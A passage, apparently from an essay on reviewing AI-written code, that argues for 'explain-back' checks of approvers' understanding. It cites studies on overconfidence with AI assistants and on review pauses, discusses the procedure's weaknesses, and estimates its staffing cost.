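An experiment and a survey indirectly support testing approvers' understanding. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and others in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Asking approvers whether they feel sure is therefore a poor substitute for asking them to predict something. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3 percent of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the 14.6 percent who gave it for a human-written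 one. Many reviewers evidently want someone who can answer for the code. The proposal by Bodkin and colleagues to audit what AI researchers understand has a similar aim.

Neither study tested explain-backs, and the procedure has weaknesses. A colleague who shares the approver's assumptions will not think to ask about a double click, just as most of the mortgage market shared the same view of house prices. Colleagues may also go easy on each other because their roles will be reversed next week. A questioner from another team would help with both problems but would have to learn the context first.

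The company that He and colleagues studied merged about 7,000 changes a month. If 10 percent of them needed a 15-minute explain-back between two people, the explain-backs would take 350 hours a month, roughly the working time of two full-time employees. Doing this for every change would take about 20 employees. The company had several hundred developers, so it could probably spare the time of two, provided that it had a reliable way to pick out the 700 changes that needed an explain-back.
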